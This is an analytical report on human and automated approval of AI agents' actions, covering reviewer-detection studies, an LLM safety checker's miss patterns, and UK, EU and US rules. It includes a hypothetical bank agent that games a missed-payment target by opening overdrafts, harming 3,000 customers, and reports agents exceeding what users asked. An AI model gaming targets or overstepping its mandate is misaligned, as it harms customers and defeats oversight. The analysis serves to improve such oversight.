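In the largest recent experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work on programming tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

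Anthropic published this result to support replacing human approval with its own automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had no code of their own to lose. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful, and the artificial setting alone is unlikely to explain the fall from 17% to 5%.

People did better when bad proposals were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action refused these seven 60% of the time, taking about eight seconds per decision. Some of their approvals may have been reasonable,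 since 30 of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which few travellers would mind. Excluding the phone call, they refused 68% of the time.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each completed six tasks with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic tests didn't detect. The researchers had warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functions. The programmers found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. They were confident in 34 of the 43 faulty solutions they handed in. Programmers who rated themselves advanced caught 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

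Doctors also sometimes accept wrong advice from AI, although the advice can still help them overall. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions, look at an AI's answer and its sources, and then keep or change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 17 of the 48 cases where the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong, the physician switched to a wrong answer.

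Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested a task closer to sign-off. Four radiologists reviewed mammograms that an AI or another radiologist had already marked. They caught 20 of the 52 cancers the first reader had missed and corrected 193 of 394 false alarms. They also overruled 13 correct findings of cancer, so missed cancers fell only from 52 to 45.

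| Study | Reviewers | Errors among the proposals | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One planted command per session | 13.6% |
| Yan | 34 people asked about every action | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Hidden defects in 2 of 6 tasks | 39% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 dermatology physicians | Roughly 1 in 8 AI answers | 65%, where the physician began with the right answer |
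| Sossavi and colleagues | 4 radiologists | 52 missed cancers and 394 false alarms in 1,760 readings | 38% of missed cancers, 49% of false alarms |

The percentages aren't directly comparable because some errors were much harder to find than others. A faint tumour is hard for anyone to spot, whereas the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment were meant to be obvious.

### Automation bias and its limits

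Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it, and researchers first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with deliberately wrong suggestions. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

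Training doctors in AI doesn't seem to stop them from accepting its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Half of them received AI advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76% of the time, compared with 91% for doctors whose advice had no planted errors. If the errors lowered accuracy only in the three cases that contained them, accuracy in those cases was about 62%. The doctors didn't have to consult the AI, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did.

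Some recent studies seem much more reassuring, but their percentages are shares of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that medical experts dropped a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments of tissue samples, or 7%. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found harm from adopting a wrong AI output in 12 observations, or 0.2%. If an AI is wrong in 2% of cases and doctors follow it in half of those, the harm rate is only 1%, even though the doctors miss half the errors. Low rates like these are good for patients, but they are weak evidence that the doctors would catch a worse AI's errors.

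Reviewers also can't catch a pattern that isn't visible in any single case. One rejected loan application can look reasonable even if the AI rejects women more often than equally qualified men. In an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. Using the fair AI reduced gender bias but didn't eliminate it, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025). To catch this kind of error, a firm would probably gain more from testing the AI on thousands of cases than from having someone approve each decision.

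### The arithmetic of missed errors

Suppose an agent proposes *N* actions, a share *p* of them are harmful, and reviewers catch a share *d* of the harmful ones. The expected number of harmful actions that pass is:

*N* × *p* × (1 − *d*)

If an agent proposes 10,000 payments a day and ten are harmful, *p* is 0.001. Checking every payment for 30 seconds takes about 83 hours a day, so the firm needs more than ten full-time reviewers. If they catch half the harmful payments, five still pass every day. At the 13.6% detection rate in Anthropic's experiment, eight or nine would pass.

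Making the agent safer can achieve as much as better review. Suppose ten of the agent's 10,000 daily payments are harmful and reviewers catch half of them, so five pass. The firm could halve that number by raising detection from 50% to 75% or by halving the agent's error rate. But older laboratory work on searching for rare targets, such as weapons in X-rayed luggage, found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, so reviewers may catch a smaller share of harmful payments as the agent improves. If only five payments a day were harmful but reviewers caught 20% of them instead of 50%, four would pass, only one fewer than before.

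Most of the experiments probably overstate how well reviewers catch errors, because their errors were more common than a good agent's would be. Errors made up 39% of the actions in Yan's study, and a third of the programmers' tasks had hidden defects, but a reviewer of a good agent might see one harmful action in a thousand. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session and had the lowest detection rate of the five groups. Their experiment differed from the others in too many ways to prove that rarity was the cause, but it most closely resembles everyday approval work.

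### From checking time to a volume limit

An approver's volume limit is the time available for checking divided by the time a real check takes, *t*. With six hours (21,600 seconds) for checking in an eight-hour day, the limit varies enormously with *t*:

| Time per check | Where the time comes from | Daily limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | Average decision in Yan's study | 2,700 |
| 30 seconds | The payments example | 720 |
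| 4 minutes | Checking an agent's answer to a research question | 90 |
| 10.8 minutes | Programming tasks in which people fixed the hidden defect | 33 |

The four-minute figure comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), in which Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues asked 12 employees of a technology company whether an agent's answers were correct. The participants could search the web and had a soft deadline of five minutes. Even at this pace, they were right only about three-quarters of the time.

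Choosing a value for *t* is the hard part. The average time across all checks is too low because it includes careless ones. At the 1.2 seconds alleged at Cigna, the formula would allow 18,000 approvals a day. The time taken by successful checks is a better starting point. In the programming study, people spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But the 10.8 minutes includes fixing the defect, so it overstates how long finding one takes.

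A regulator could find out how much time approvers need by giving them files with known errors and different amounts of time, then looking for the point at which more time stops helping. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that time pressure had little effect on how often the experts gave way to wrong advice but made the resulting mistakes larger. The regulator would therefore have to measure the size of the errors that approvers let through as well as count them.

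Capping how many payments each person approves doesn't limit the total harm. If a firm splits 10,000 daily payments among more people and they still catch half the errors, five harmful payments still pass each day. To reduce that to one, the firm would have to catch 90% of errors or cap the agent at 2,000 payments a day. At 90 checks per person per day, reviewing all 10,000 properly would take 111 people. Few firms would pay for that, which is a strong reason to use sign-off within limits for payments and keep per-action sign-off for decisions that are rarer or do more damage.

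### Planting test errors

An approver's employer or regulator could plant false requests among the real ones and record how many the approver refuses. Approving a planted request must have no effect, as in Anthropic's experiment. With 100 planted requests and a detection rate near 50%, the margin of error is about ten percentage points. At two requests per working day, reaching 100 would take ten weeks.

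There is less evidence that planted errors make people more attentive. Dissanayake and colleagues showed programmers how their first three solutions had performed, and detection of hidden defects rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Everyone got the feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

The same study suggests that any extra alertness wears off quickly. When a hidden defect came straight after a task with an obvious failure, programmers caught 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they caught one of 11. These numbers are small, and when the researchers pooled all the cases, programmers caught hidden defects at about the same rate before an obvious failure as after one. Still, one planted error a month probably won't keep an approver alert. Planted errors also test only for the kinds of mistake somebody thought to plant.

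### Showing evidence with the request

Giving the reviewer evidence can make an AI's wrong proposal more convincing. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether the AI's sources supported its answer. When the AI was wrong, physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support the AI, but in only eight of 23 where one did. Supporting sources also helped physicians accept good advice. Those who had started with a wrong answer adopted the AI's correct one 77% of the time if a source seemed to support it and 34% if none did.

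Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found a similar problem with a clearer display. Their new screen listed the task's requirements, ticked those the agent had assessed as met, and linked each to the relevant step. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new screen and 35 of 48 with the old one. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new screen and 3.6 with the old one. The study was small, but green ticks based on the agent's own reasoning could easily make people more confident in wrong answers.

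In both studies, the AI under review had selected or interpreted the evidence. The order against the Hanna law firm required the original lender's documents, which the firm's software hadn't written. Neither study tested such independent evidence. Approvers would probably check an agent better with it too, for example if the bank sent them the supplier's registered account details instead of letting the agent summarise them.

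### Asking about fewer actions

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's argument that an agent should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person. It also cites warnings from Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity about "approval fatigue", in which people who see too many approval requests stop checking them carefully. Sending people fewer requests should leave them more attention for each one.

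Yan's experiment only weakly supports this idea. For 44 participants, a language model automatically allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten, including all seven that went too far. These participants spent about 12 seconds on each decision, compared with eight for participants who saw all 18 requests. But they approved the seven actions that went too far 46% of the time, compared with 40% for the other group. The filter saved work but didn't make people better at refusing. Nothing in the requests showed that a model had singled them out, and giving a reason for the referral might have helped.

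But people can ignore warnings too. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists reviewed 115 slides with and without an AI that displayed its confidence. They detected 83% of invasive cancers without the AI and 89% with it. But in 19 readings, both the AI and the pathologist missed the cancer. Those readings came from six slides, and the less experienced pathologists followed the AI even though it had marked its confidence as low on all six.

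Another 35 of Yan's participants wrote standing rules for the assistant in advance, a lay version of sign-off within limits. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Yan recruited some of this group later, so the comparison with the others is imperfect. Still, the result suggests that people who are allowed to set limits may postpone the decision instead, which a professional approver who had to set a £500 ceiling couldn't do.

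### A second reviewer, human or machine

If two reviewers each catch half the errors and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 75%. The benefit is smaller if both tend to miss the same errors, or if one relies on the other, as LCF's second signatory relied on Huisamen's form. In a study by Sossavi and colleagues, radiologists who saw the first reader's marks still missed most of the cancers that reader had missed. They corrected more errors when they knew whether the marks came from an AI or a colleague. They were also more likely to overturn a mistake by the AI than one by a person, mainly by dismissing the AI's false alarms. A sign-off system should therefore at least show the reviewer who or what prepared the proposal.

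A language model can also be the second reviewer. Anthropic's "auto mode" uses one to check Claude Code's riskier actions, and it has been the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans since August 2026. In Anthropic's test, it blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers saw, with no decline in longer sessions. Anthropic had reported that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and wrongly stopped 0.4% of ordinary actions.

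Those last two rates would make the payments example much more manageable. The checker would stop about eight of the ten harmful payments and 40 harmless ones. One person could spend seven minutes reviewing each of those 48 payments and finish in less than six hours. The rates come from programming, so a checker for payments might do better or worse.

If a person approves or refuses each of the 48 flagged payments, and refuses only 54% of the harmful ones, as in Yan's filtered group, the checker and the person together stop about 45% of harmful payments. The checker alone would have stopped 83%. Keeping a flagged payment blocked unless the approver records evidence for releasing it would be safer.

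A machine checker may also miss the same problems as the people it assists. Anthropic's testers caught 15% of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it missed, or six of 116. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. Adding the testers to auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

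The checker and the agent may have even more in common because both are Claude models. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the checker so that a persuasive but wrong argument can't sway it. In tests, the checker did worse when it could read both those explanations and the results of the agent's earlier steps. But hiding the explanations doesn't remove habits the two models learned from similar training. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. An agent that misread the user's request in the same way would pass this check.

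A firm could use a checker from a different developer, which might make different mistakes. None of these experiments compared this with using a checker from the same developer, so the size of any benefit is unknown. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

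## What UK, EU and US rules ask of firms that deploy AI agents

UK financial rules let a bank use an AI agent to decide loan applications without a person approving each decision. The bank and its senior managers are responsible for the results, and they choose whether and where a person must approve decisions. The EU will require human oversight of some such systems from December 2027, but it will rarely require approval of each decision. US brokers must already have a qualified person approve some messages to investors, including those written by AI, before sending them.

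### How much UK firms let agents do

Few UK financial firms yet let agents take consequential actions. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey on the subject, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms replied and 105 of them answered detailed questions about agents. Eighty per cent of the 105 had deployed agents, often of more than one kind:

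| What the agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with some autonomy, but need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

The 2% amounts to about two firms. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within the next year, to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. The firms reported their own use and plans, and they may not be typical of the industry.

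Nearly half the firms have something close to sign-off within limits, since somebody must have written the predefined rules. But the figures don't show who wrote them or whether that person would be accountable for a mistake. Almost all the firms (94%) had a company-wide AI policy, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews.

### The Mills Review

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director at the regulator, to study how AI could change retail finance by 2030. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) sorts uses of AI into five levels by what the human does. It also assesses how well the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives personally accountable for parts of a firm, would work at each level.

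| Level | Human's role | Example | Senior Managers Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | AI summarises a product's terms | Works well |
| 2 | Collaborator | AI and user compare savings accounts together | Works well |
| 3 | Consultant | AI draws up a plan for switching provider and asks for preferences | Works well, but people may need to challenge the AI |
| 4 | Approver | AI prepares a transfer and a person authorises it | Oversight becomes harder |
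| 5 | Observer | AI acts within set boundaries and a person monitors it | Human control becomes hard to prove |

Mills uses "approver" for anyone who authorises the AI's next step, including a customer with no licence or training, so a level 4 system may not involve accountable sign-off. Level 5 could be sign-off within limits if a licensed person set those limits and answered for them, but the scale doesn't require that.

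The review recognises that human oversight can fail when reviewers have too much to check, lack information or trust the AI too readily. It still lets firms choose whether a person approves an action beforehand, supervises the agent while it works or looks only at exceptions, depending on the risk and whether the action can be reversed. Mills expects firms to automate routine, reversible tasks first. That is sensible, but a firm that saves money by automating also decides which tasks count as routine.

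He thinks the FCA should develop its own AI up to level 4 but not level 5, so that human supervisors keep making the key decisions. He doesn't propose the same limit for banks. He also wants the FCA's AI Lab, which helps firms test AI, to study new models without becoming "a certification function", so no public body would approve an agent before a firm deployed it.

### The FCA's guidance

The FCA doesn't plan extra rules for AI and relies on existing ones, such as the Consumer Duty. *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (LawFuel, 2026), a Latham & Watkins article, reports that many firms liked this policy but couldn't tell how the existing rules applied to new uses of AI. The House of Commons Treasury Committee had asked the FCA for comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026.

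On 19 October the FCA responded with *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice in the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and firms' ability to keep working when something breaks. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA wants agents to have clear limits that protect consumers. But David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued that the examples did little to clarify what the regulator expects (Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). Examples of good practice aren't binding, so a firm can depart from them if it can show that it met the underlying rule another way.

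The FCA followed with guidance specifically on agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), on 24 November. Albu explains in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) that a firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance whether they built the agent or bought it. They must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy the agent has, the risks it creates, and the controls needed to manage those risks in real time and in stress situations. As Albu describes it, the guidance does not list actions that a person must approve.

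The FCA and the other members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum had recently issued a joint statement on personal AI agents, which act for a customer instead of a firm. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* lists the other members as the competition, data protection and communications regulators. All four could have an interest in one agent that reads a customer's emails, picks a loan and applies for it. Financial Institutions News reports that the four agree that their existing regimes cover agents.

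### Customers who send agents

Banks will also have to deal with their customers' AI agents. The FCA expects a bank to work out how to recognise such an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent is allowed to do. It also asks firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all, and what liability they would take on if they did. This is difficult because, as Mills points out, existing payment rules assume that a human approves the payment.

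Mills recommends that the FCA develop a framework in which every agent carries a mandate that a bank can verify. The mandate would identify the customer and specify what the agent may do and up to what limit, and the customer could withdraw it. A bank could then refuse a £900 payment from an agent with a £500 limit, even if the agent reported that the customer had agreed.

This resembles sign-off within limits, except that an ordinary customer sets the limits. Yan's experiment suggests that many people wouldn't set them well, and a bank wouldn't correct a bad limit by enforcing it.

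Mills would prefer to write the standards into Open Finance, a programme to let customers share their financial data between companies. He accepts that Open Finance may develop more slowly than AI, in which case agents would manage savings and insurance before common standards existed. The framework would also have to settle who pays when an agent stays within its mandate but does something its owner never wanted.

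### What counts as "reasonable steps"

Under the Senior Managers Regime, each senior manager has a written statement of the areas they are responsible for. The Financial Services and Markets Act lets the FCA penalise a manager if it can establish that:

1. the firm broke a rule;
2. the manager was responsible for the activity in which the breach happened; and
3. the manager didn't take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to stop the breach from happening or continuing.

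The test concerns how the manager ran the area, so passing it doesn't require approving any particular action, and a manager can fail it even if somebody else made the mistake. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the former chief information officer of TSB, a UK bank, £81,620 under a similar conduct rule. TSB had moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The regulator found that he hadn't done enough to make sure the supplier running the system was ready.

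That case is a warning to managers who buy agents, because a supplier's word is weak evidence for the same reason the LCF managers' word was. Only 24% of the firms in the Bank of England survey said they understood their suppliers' AI systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

### When nobody could have foreseen it

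Critics say the test leaves an accountability gap if an agent does something no manager could have predicted. A manager can't reasonably be expected to take steps against a danger nobody could have known about, so the third condition fails and the FCA can't penalise any manager. The agent can't be liable, because AI systems have no legal personality in the UK. The firm still answers for the breach and may have to compensate customers, so the gap is in personal accountability.

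Suppose a bank tells an agent to reduce missed loan payments. The agent finds it can open overdrafts for customers and use the money to pay their loans. Missed payments fall, but 3,000 customers end up deeper in debt. The manager had tested the agent for rudeness, wrong balances and leaks of personal data, but nobody at the bank had imagined it would use overdrafts this way.

Whether the manager should have foreseen the problem depends on how specifically one describes it. Few people would have predicted that the agent would pay loans out of overdrafts. But it is easy to predict that an agent with a numerical target will use whatever powers it has to reach that target. The FCA could reasonably argue that a careful manager would have removed this agent's power to open overdrafts, which it didn't need. On this view, the gap is much narrower than it first appears, because a manager can limit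 what an agent can do without predicting what it will try.

The test also covers steps to stop a breach from continuing. Even if the first overdraft was a surprise, a manager who ignored complaints about it would risk failing the test. This part of the test helps less with a fast agent, which might open all 3,000 overdrafts in a night, before anyone complains.

A gap remains when an agent misuses a power it needs. For example, an agent that decides loan applications must be able to refuse them, and it may refuse people for a reason that nobody spots in testing. Mills expects the difficulty to grow at levels 4 and 5, as models become harder to understand and continue to change after their initial tests. He agrees with the firms that the regime should stay as it is, but wants the FCA to clarify which steps would be reasonable. He adds that better testing tools and more transparent models could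 make the duty easier to meet.

Clearer guidance would help honest managers, though it could also give the others a checklist to complete, as Huisamen did at LCF. Parliament could instead make managers prove that they took reasonable steps. It passed such a law for senior bankers in 2013, then replaced it in 2016 with the present test, which requires the regulator to prove that they didn't. Reversing the burden of proof would close more of the gap, but it would also punish some managers who had merely kept poor records, and might persuade cautious ones not to use agents even where agents were safer than staff.

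Mills makes a good case for keeping individuals responsible in some form. A firm racing its competitors to deploy AI may accept fines as a cost of doing business, but an executive can't so easily accept losing a career. Per-action sign-off would make it easier to identify who approved a bad decision, but it wouldn't help that person spot a problem no one could have foreseen.

### When the provider needs its own licence

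A company needs FCA authorisation if it carries on a listed activity by way of business, whatever technology it uses and even if it calls itself a technology provider. Albu reports that the FCA's list of activities that may require authorisation includes payment services, credit broking and financial advice.

A software company that sells an agent to a bank, which then runs it, probably needs no licence, because the bank is carrying on the regulated activity. If the company instead offers the public an agent that moves money out of their accounts, it is probably providing a payment service. An agent that finds somebody a loan may make its provider a credit broker. A provider whose agent recommends a particular fund after asking about the customer's age, debts and plans may be giving regulated advice.

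General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify. Mills found that about 26% of people trust tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, though few realise they may have no formal way to get their money back if the advice is wrong. These tools can give more personal answers than a licensed firm is allowed to give without full advice permissions. The FCA expects AI providers to state the limits of such answers and back this up with safeguards.

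Mills recommended a review of general-purpose chatbots outside the FCA's remit within three to six months, or by early January 2027. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) assumes that the FCA will carry out the review. The FCA could respond with new guidance or keep its current approach, but only the Treasury and Parliament can change which activities need a licence. Until then, a software update that lets an agent complete purchases it used to only suggest could move its provider from unregulated to regulated business.

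### When an agent's message is a financial promotion

The section 21 ban applies whether a human or an AI agent writes the advert. If an unlicensed company's AI sales agent emails people to sell them minibonds, the company has communicated a financial promotion, as it would have with a brochure. The FCA's November guidance lists promotions among the activities for which an agent's provider may need authorisation.

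A message counts as a promotion only if it invites or induces somebody to invest. An agent that answers "which bonds pay more than 6%?" with a neutral list is probably just giving information. If it then urges the customer to put £5,000 into one of them today, and its provider earns a commission on the sale, the message looks much more like a promotion. Mills expects referral fees and paid placement to become more common in AI services, so providers will often have a reason to let their agents persuade customers.

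An unlicensed provider could ask a firm that has passed through the gateway to approve the agent's messages. But the FCA's ban on approving promotions made in an "interactive dialogue" may rule this out, if a typed chat with an agent counts as one. The Treasury's Financial Promotion Order gives three signs that a message is not part of such a dialogue: everyone receives the same words, the system keeps a record that the recipient can consult, and the system doesn't normally enable or require an immediate reply. A chat usually leaves a record but shows neither of the other signs, so the ban may well apply.

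Even if chats fell outside the ban, the approver would have to read every promotional reply before the agent sent it. A provider that wants its agent to sell investments will probably find it easier to get a licence. It could then issue its own promotions without an outside approver, as LCF did.

### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU regulates AI according to its use. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) noted that this had left banks uncertain about how the law would treat agents. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance. An agent that only pays a company's invoices isn't on the list, however much money it handles.

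Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, interpret its output, override its decisions and stop it. Developers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may not achieve much, judging by the doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to evaluate AI output and still followed its errors.

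Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. The organisation must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if it presents a serious risk.

Neither article generally requires a person to approve a decision before it takes effect. A lender whose system refuses 1,000 applicants a day might comply by having a few trained staff watch for problems and intervene when they find one. A lender that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act contains no equivalent of the Senior Managers Regime for the people who oversee the system.

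The Act is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a list of suspects. Under Article 14, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This is per-action approval, and requiring separate checks addresses the problem of a second reviewer who relies on the first. But the Act lets EU or national law drop the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate, and such systems are most likely to be used in those fields.

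None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in products that already need safety checks, such as lifts. An amendment in force since July 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A European bank can therefore use AI to score borrowers without following Articles 14 and 26 until December 2027, although banking, consumer and data protection law still apply.

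### Approval of messages to US investors

US brokers have worked for years under a rule that requires approval case by case. FINRA's Rule 2210 requires a registered principal, a supervisor who has passed a qualifying exam, to approve each "retail communication" before the broker uses it. The broker must keep a record of who approved it and when. The principal normally works for the broker, so the rule doesn't remove the pressure an employer can put on an approver. It also sets no minimum reading time and no cap on approvals.

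A retail communication is a written message that reaches more than 25 ordinary investors within 30 days. A message to 25 or fewer is "correspondence", which the broker must supervise but need not approve in advance. Brokers can also supervise posts in interactive online forums like correspondence.

FINRA made this distinction when writing to thousands of people individually took a lot of work. An agent can write a separate message to each of 10,000 customers in one campaign. If the messages really differ, each is probably correspondence, which no principal has to read before it is sent. If the agent has only changed the names and a few phrases, FINRA would have good grounds for treating them all as one retail communication. The more an agent tailors its sales messages, the less likely they are to need approval, even though tailored messages may be more persuasive and harder to check.

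FINRA told brokers in 2024 that its rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology, and that a firm is responsible for its communications whether a person or a machine writes them. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA warned that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond what the user intended. It suggested that brokers consider where to keep a "human in the loop", how to track what agents do and how to restrict their powers.

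These are suggestions, so US brokers, like UK banks, mostly decide for themselves which of an agent's actions need approval. An agent's share orders must still pass the broker's automatic limits. Rule 2210 would require a principal to approve an agent's newsletter to 26 customers, but not a trade the agent placed for one of them, because the rule covers communications.

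## The cases compared, and a licensed-approver scheme for AI agents

The table below answers the five questions about sign-off for each of the main schemes, and adds how fast each one works and how its failures came to light:

| Scheme | Who approves | What they must check | What one approval covers | Who pays | What the approver can lose | Speed | How failure came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
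| UK approvers before 2024 | Any authorised firm | Whether the advert is fair, clear and not misleading | One advert | The company selling the investment | Its licence and its assets, often small | 3–4 adverts a week on average | Bonds failed and investors complained |
| LCF | Its own compliance director | The same | One promotion | LCF, as his employer | His career, plus a fine | Hundreds of promotions in under three years | An FCA employee noticed LCF's name by chance, after years of outside warnings |
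| UK approvers since 2024 | Firms with a specific permission | The same, and whether the claims are attainable | One advert, with monitoring afterwards | The company selling the investment | Its permission as well | No total published | The FCA reviewed ten firms |
| Cigna | A medical director | Whether care was medically necessary | A batch of claims | Cigna, as employer | Unclear; patients sued Cigna | 1.2 seconds a claim, which Cigna disputes | Journalists obtained internal records |
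| Hanna law firm | A lawyer | Whether the debt is owed | One lawsuit | The firm, from its clients' fees | A share of a $3.1 million penalty, for partners | Under a minute a lawsuit | A regulator sued |
| US share brokers | The broker | Credit, price, size and repetition | Every order within the limits | Trading clients | Its own capital | Up to 1,000 orders a second | Losses appeared within minutes |
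| Garfield | A solicitor | Every output, later a sample | One output at first | The firm, from its clients' fees | A career | No figures published | No failure reported |
| Doctronic | A Utah doctor | Whether the renewal is appropriate | One renewal at first | Doctronic | Less once the AI sends renewals itself | No figures published | Reviewing doctors queried 9% of the AI's renewals |

In all of these schemes, a party that gains when the action goes ahead pays for the checking, and no scheme limits how many approvals one person may give. Approvers rarely exposed their own failures, which investors, journalists and regulators usually uncovered, often years later. Doctronic is an exception because its doctors record whether they agree with each recommendation, so disagreements can be found even if no patient complains.

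The causes of failure were less alike. By the CFPB's account, reviewers at Hanna had too little time. Equity for Growth had too little reason to refuse, and Knight Capital's failure came from an unforeseen fault. Hiring more reviewers would have helped people in Georgia who didn't owe the money, but not the minibond investors.

The schemes also differ in who bears the loss from a mistake and how soon it appears. Knight lost its own money and knew within the hour. Minibond investors lost theirs over years, after the approver had collected its fee. Pension savings are more like minibonds, since a bad transfer may not be discovered until the saver retires. An approval scheme for pensions therefore needs to find mistakes before the losses appear.

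### Where the advert comparison holds and where it fails

Much like a minibond issuer, an unlicensed developer couldn't lawfully deal with the public alone, so it would pay a licensed firm to approve its agent. It could shop around for a lenient approver, and weak developers would have the most reason to do so because strong ones could get their own licences.

The comparison fails because an approver can't review everything an agent might do. A brochure is a fixed text, so one person can read all of it and every investor gets the same words. If an agent's choice depends on 20 yes-or-no facts about a saver, there are more than a million possible combinations, and an approver can test only some of them. The agent will also read documents and websites that didn't exist when it was tested. And its behaviour can change when the supplier updates the underlying model, even if the developer hasn't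 changed any code.

Someone who reads an advert can also ignore it, so the final decision remains theirs. But once a saver has given an agent authority over a pension, a wrong approval can lead directly to a wrong transfer.

In some ways an agent is easier to control than an advert. An approver can test it on thousands of invented savers before any real one uses it. Software can also log each transfer, cap the amount and stop the agent within seconds, whereas a misleading brochure stays in people's homes. The approver should therefore approve one version of the agent, for a list of tasks and within limits, rather than approve it as they would a text. They should also keep the power to switch it off.

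### Regulatory markets

Most proposals for private oversight of AI would have the overseer check a company or a model, not approve particular actions. The most developed, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), proposes that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. The government would set an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and each private regulator would work out how to achieve it.

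They argue that governments can't write technical rules fast enough, while industry-written standards leave political choices to unelected people. Private regulators would compete on price and efficiency, but probably not on leniency, because a regulator would lose its licence if its clients missed the government's target. The government could check on a private regulator of banks, for example, by auditing a random sample of its clients' transactions for money laundering.

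The UK gateway partly tests this idea. Its private overseers are licensed and charge their clients, but it has no target for the share of approved adverts that may mislead and no published measure of that share. Without the target, approvers can still compete for clients by being lenient.

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that private regulators might help their clients cheat, that a field with only two or three AI companies might not support several competing regulators, and that governments might fail to pay for proper supervision. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as warnings. Clark works for Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to hire a regulator, though the proposal doesn't obviously favour it.

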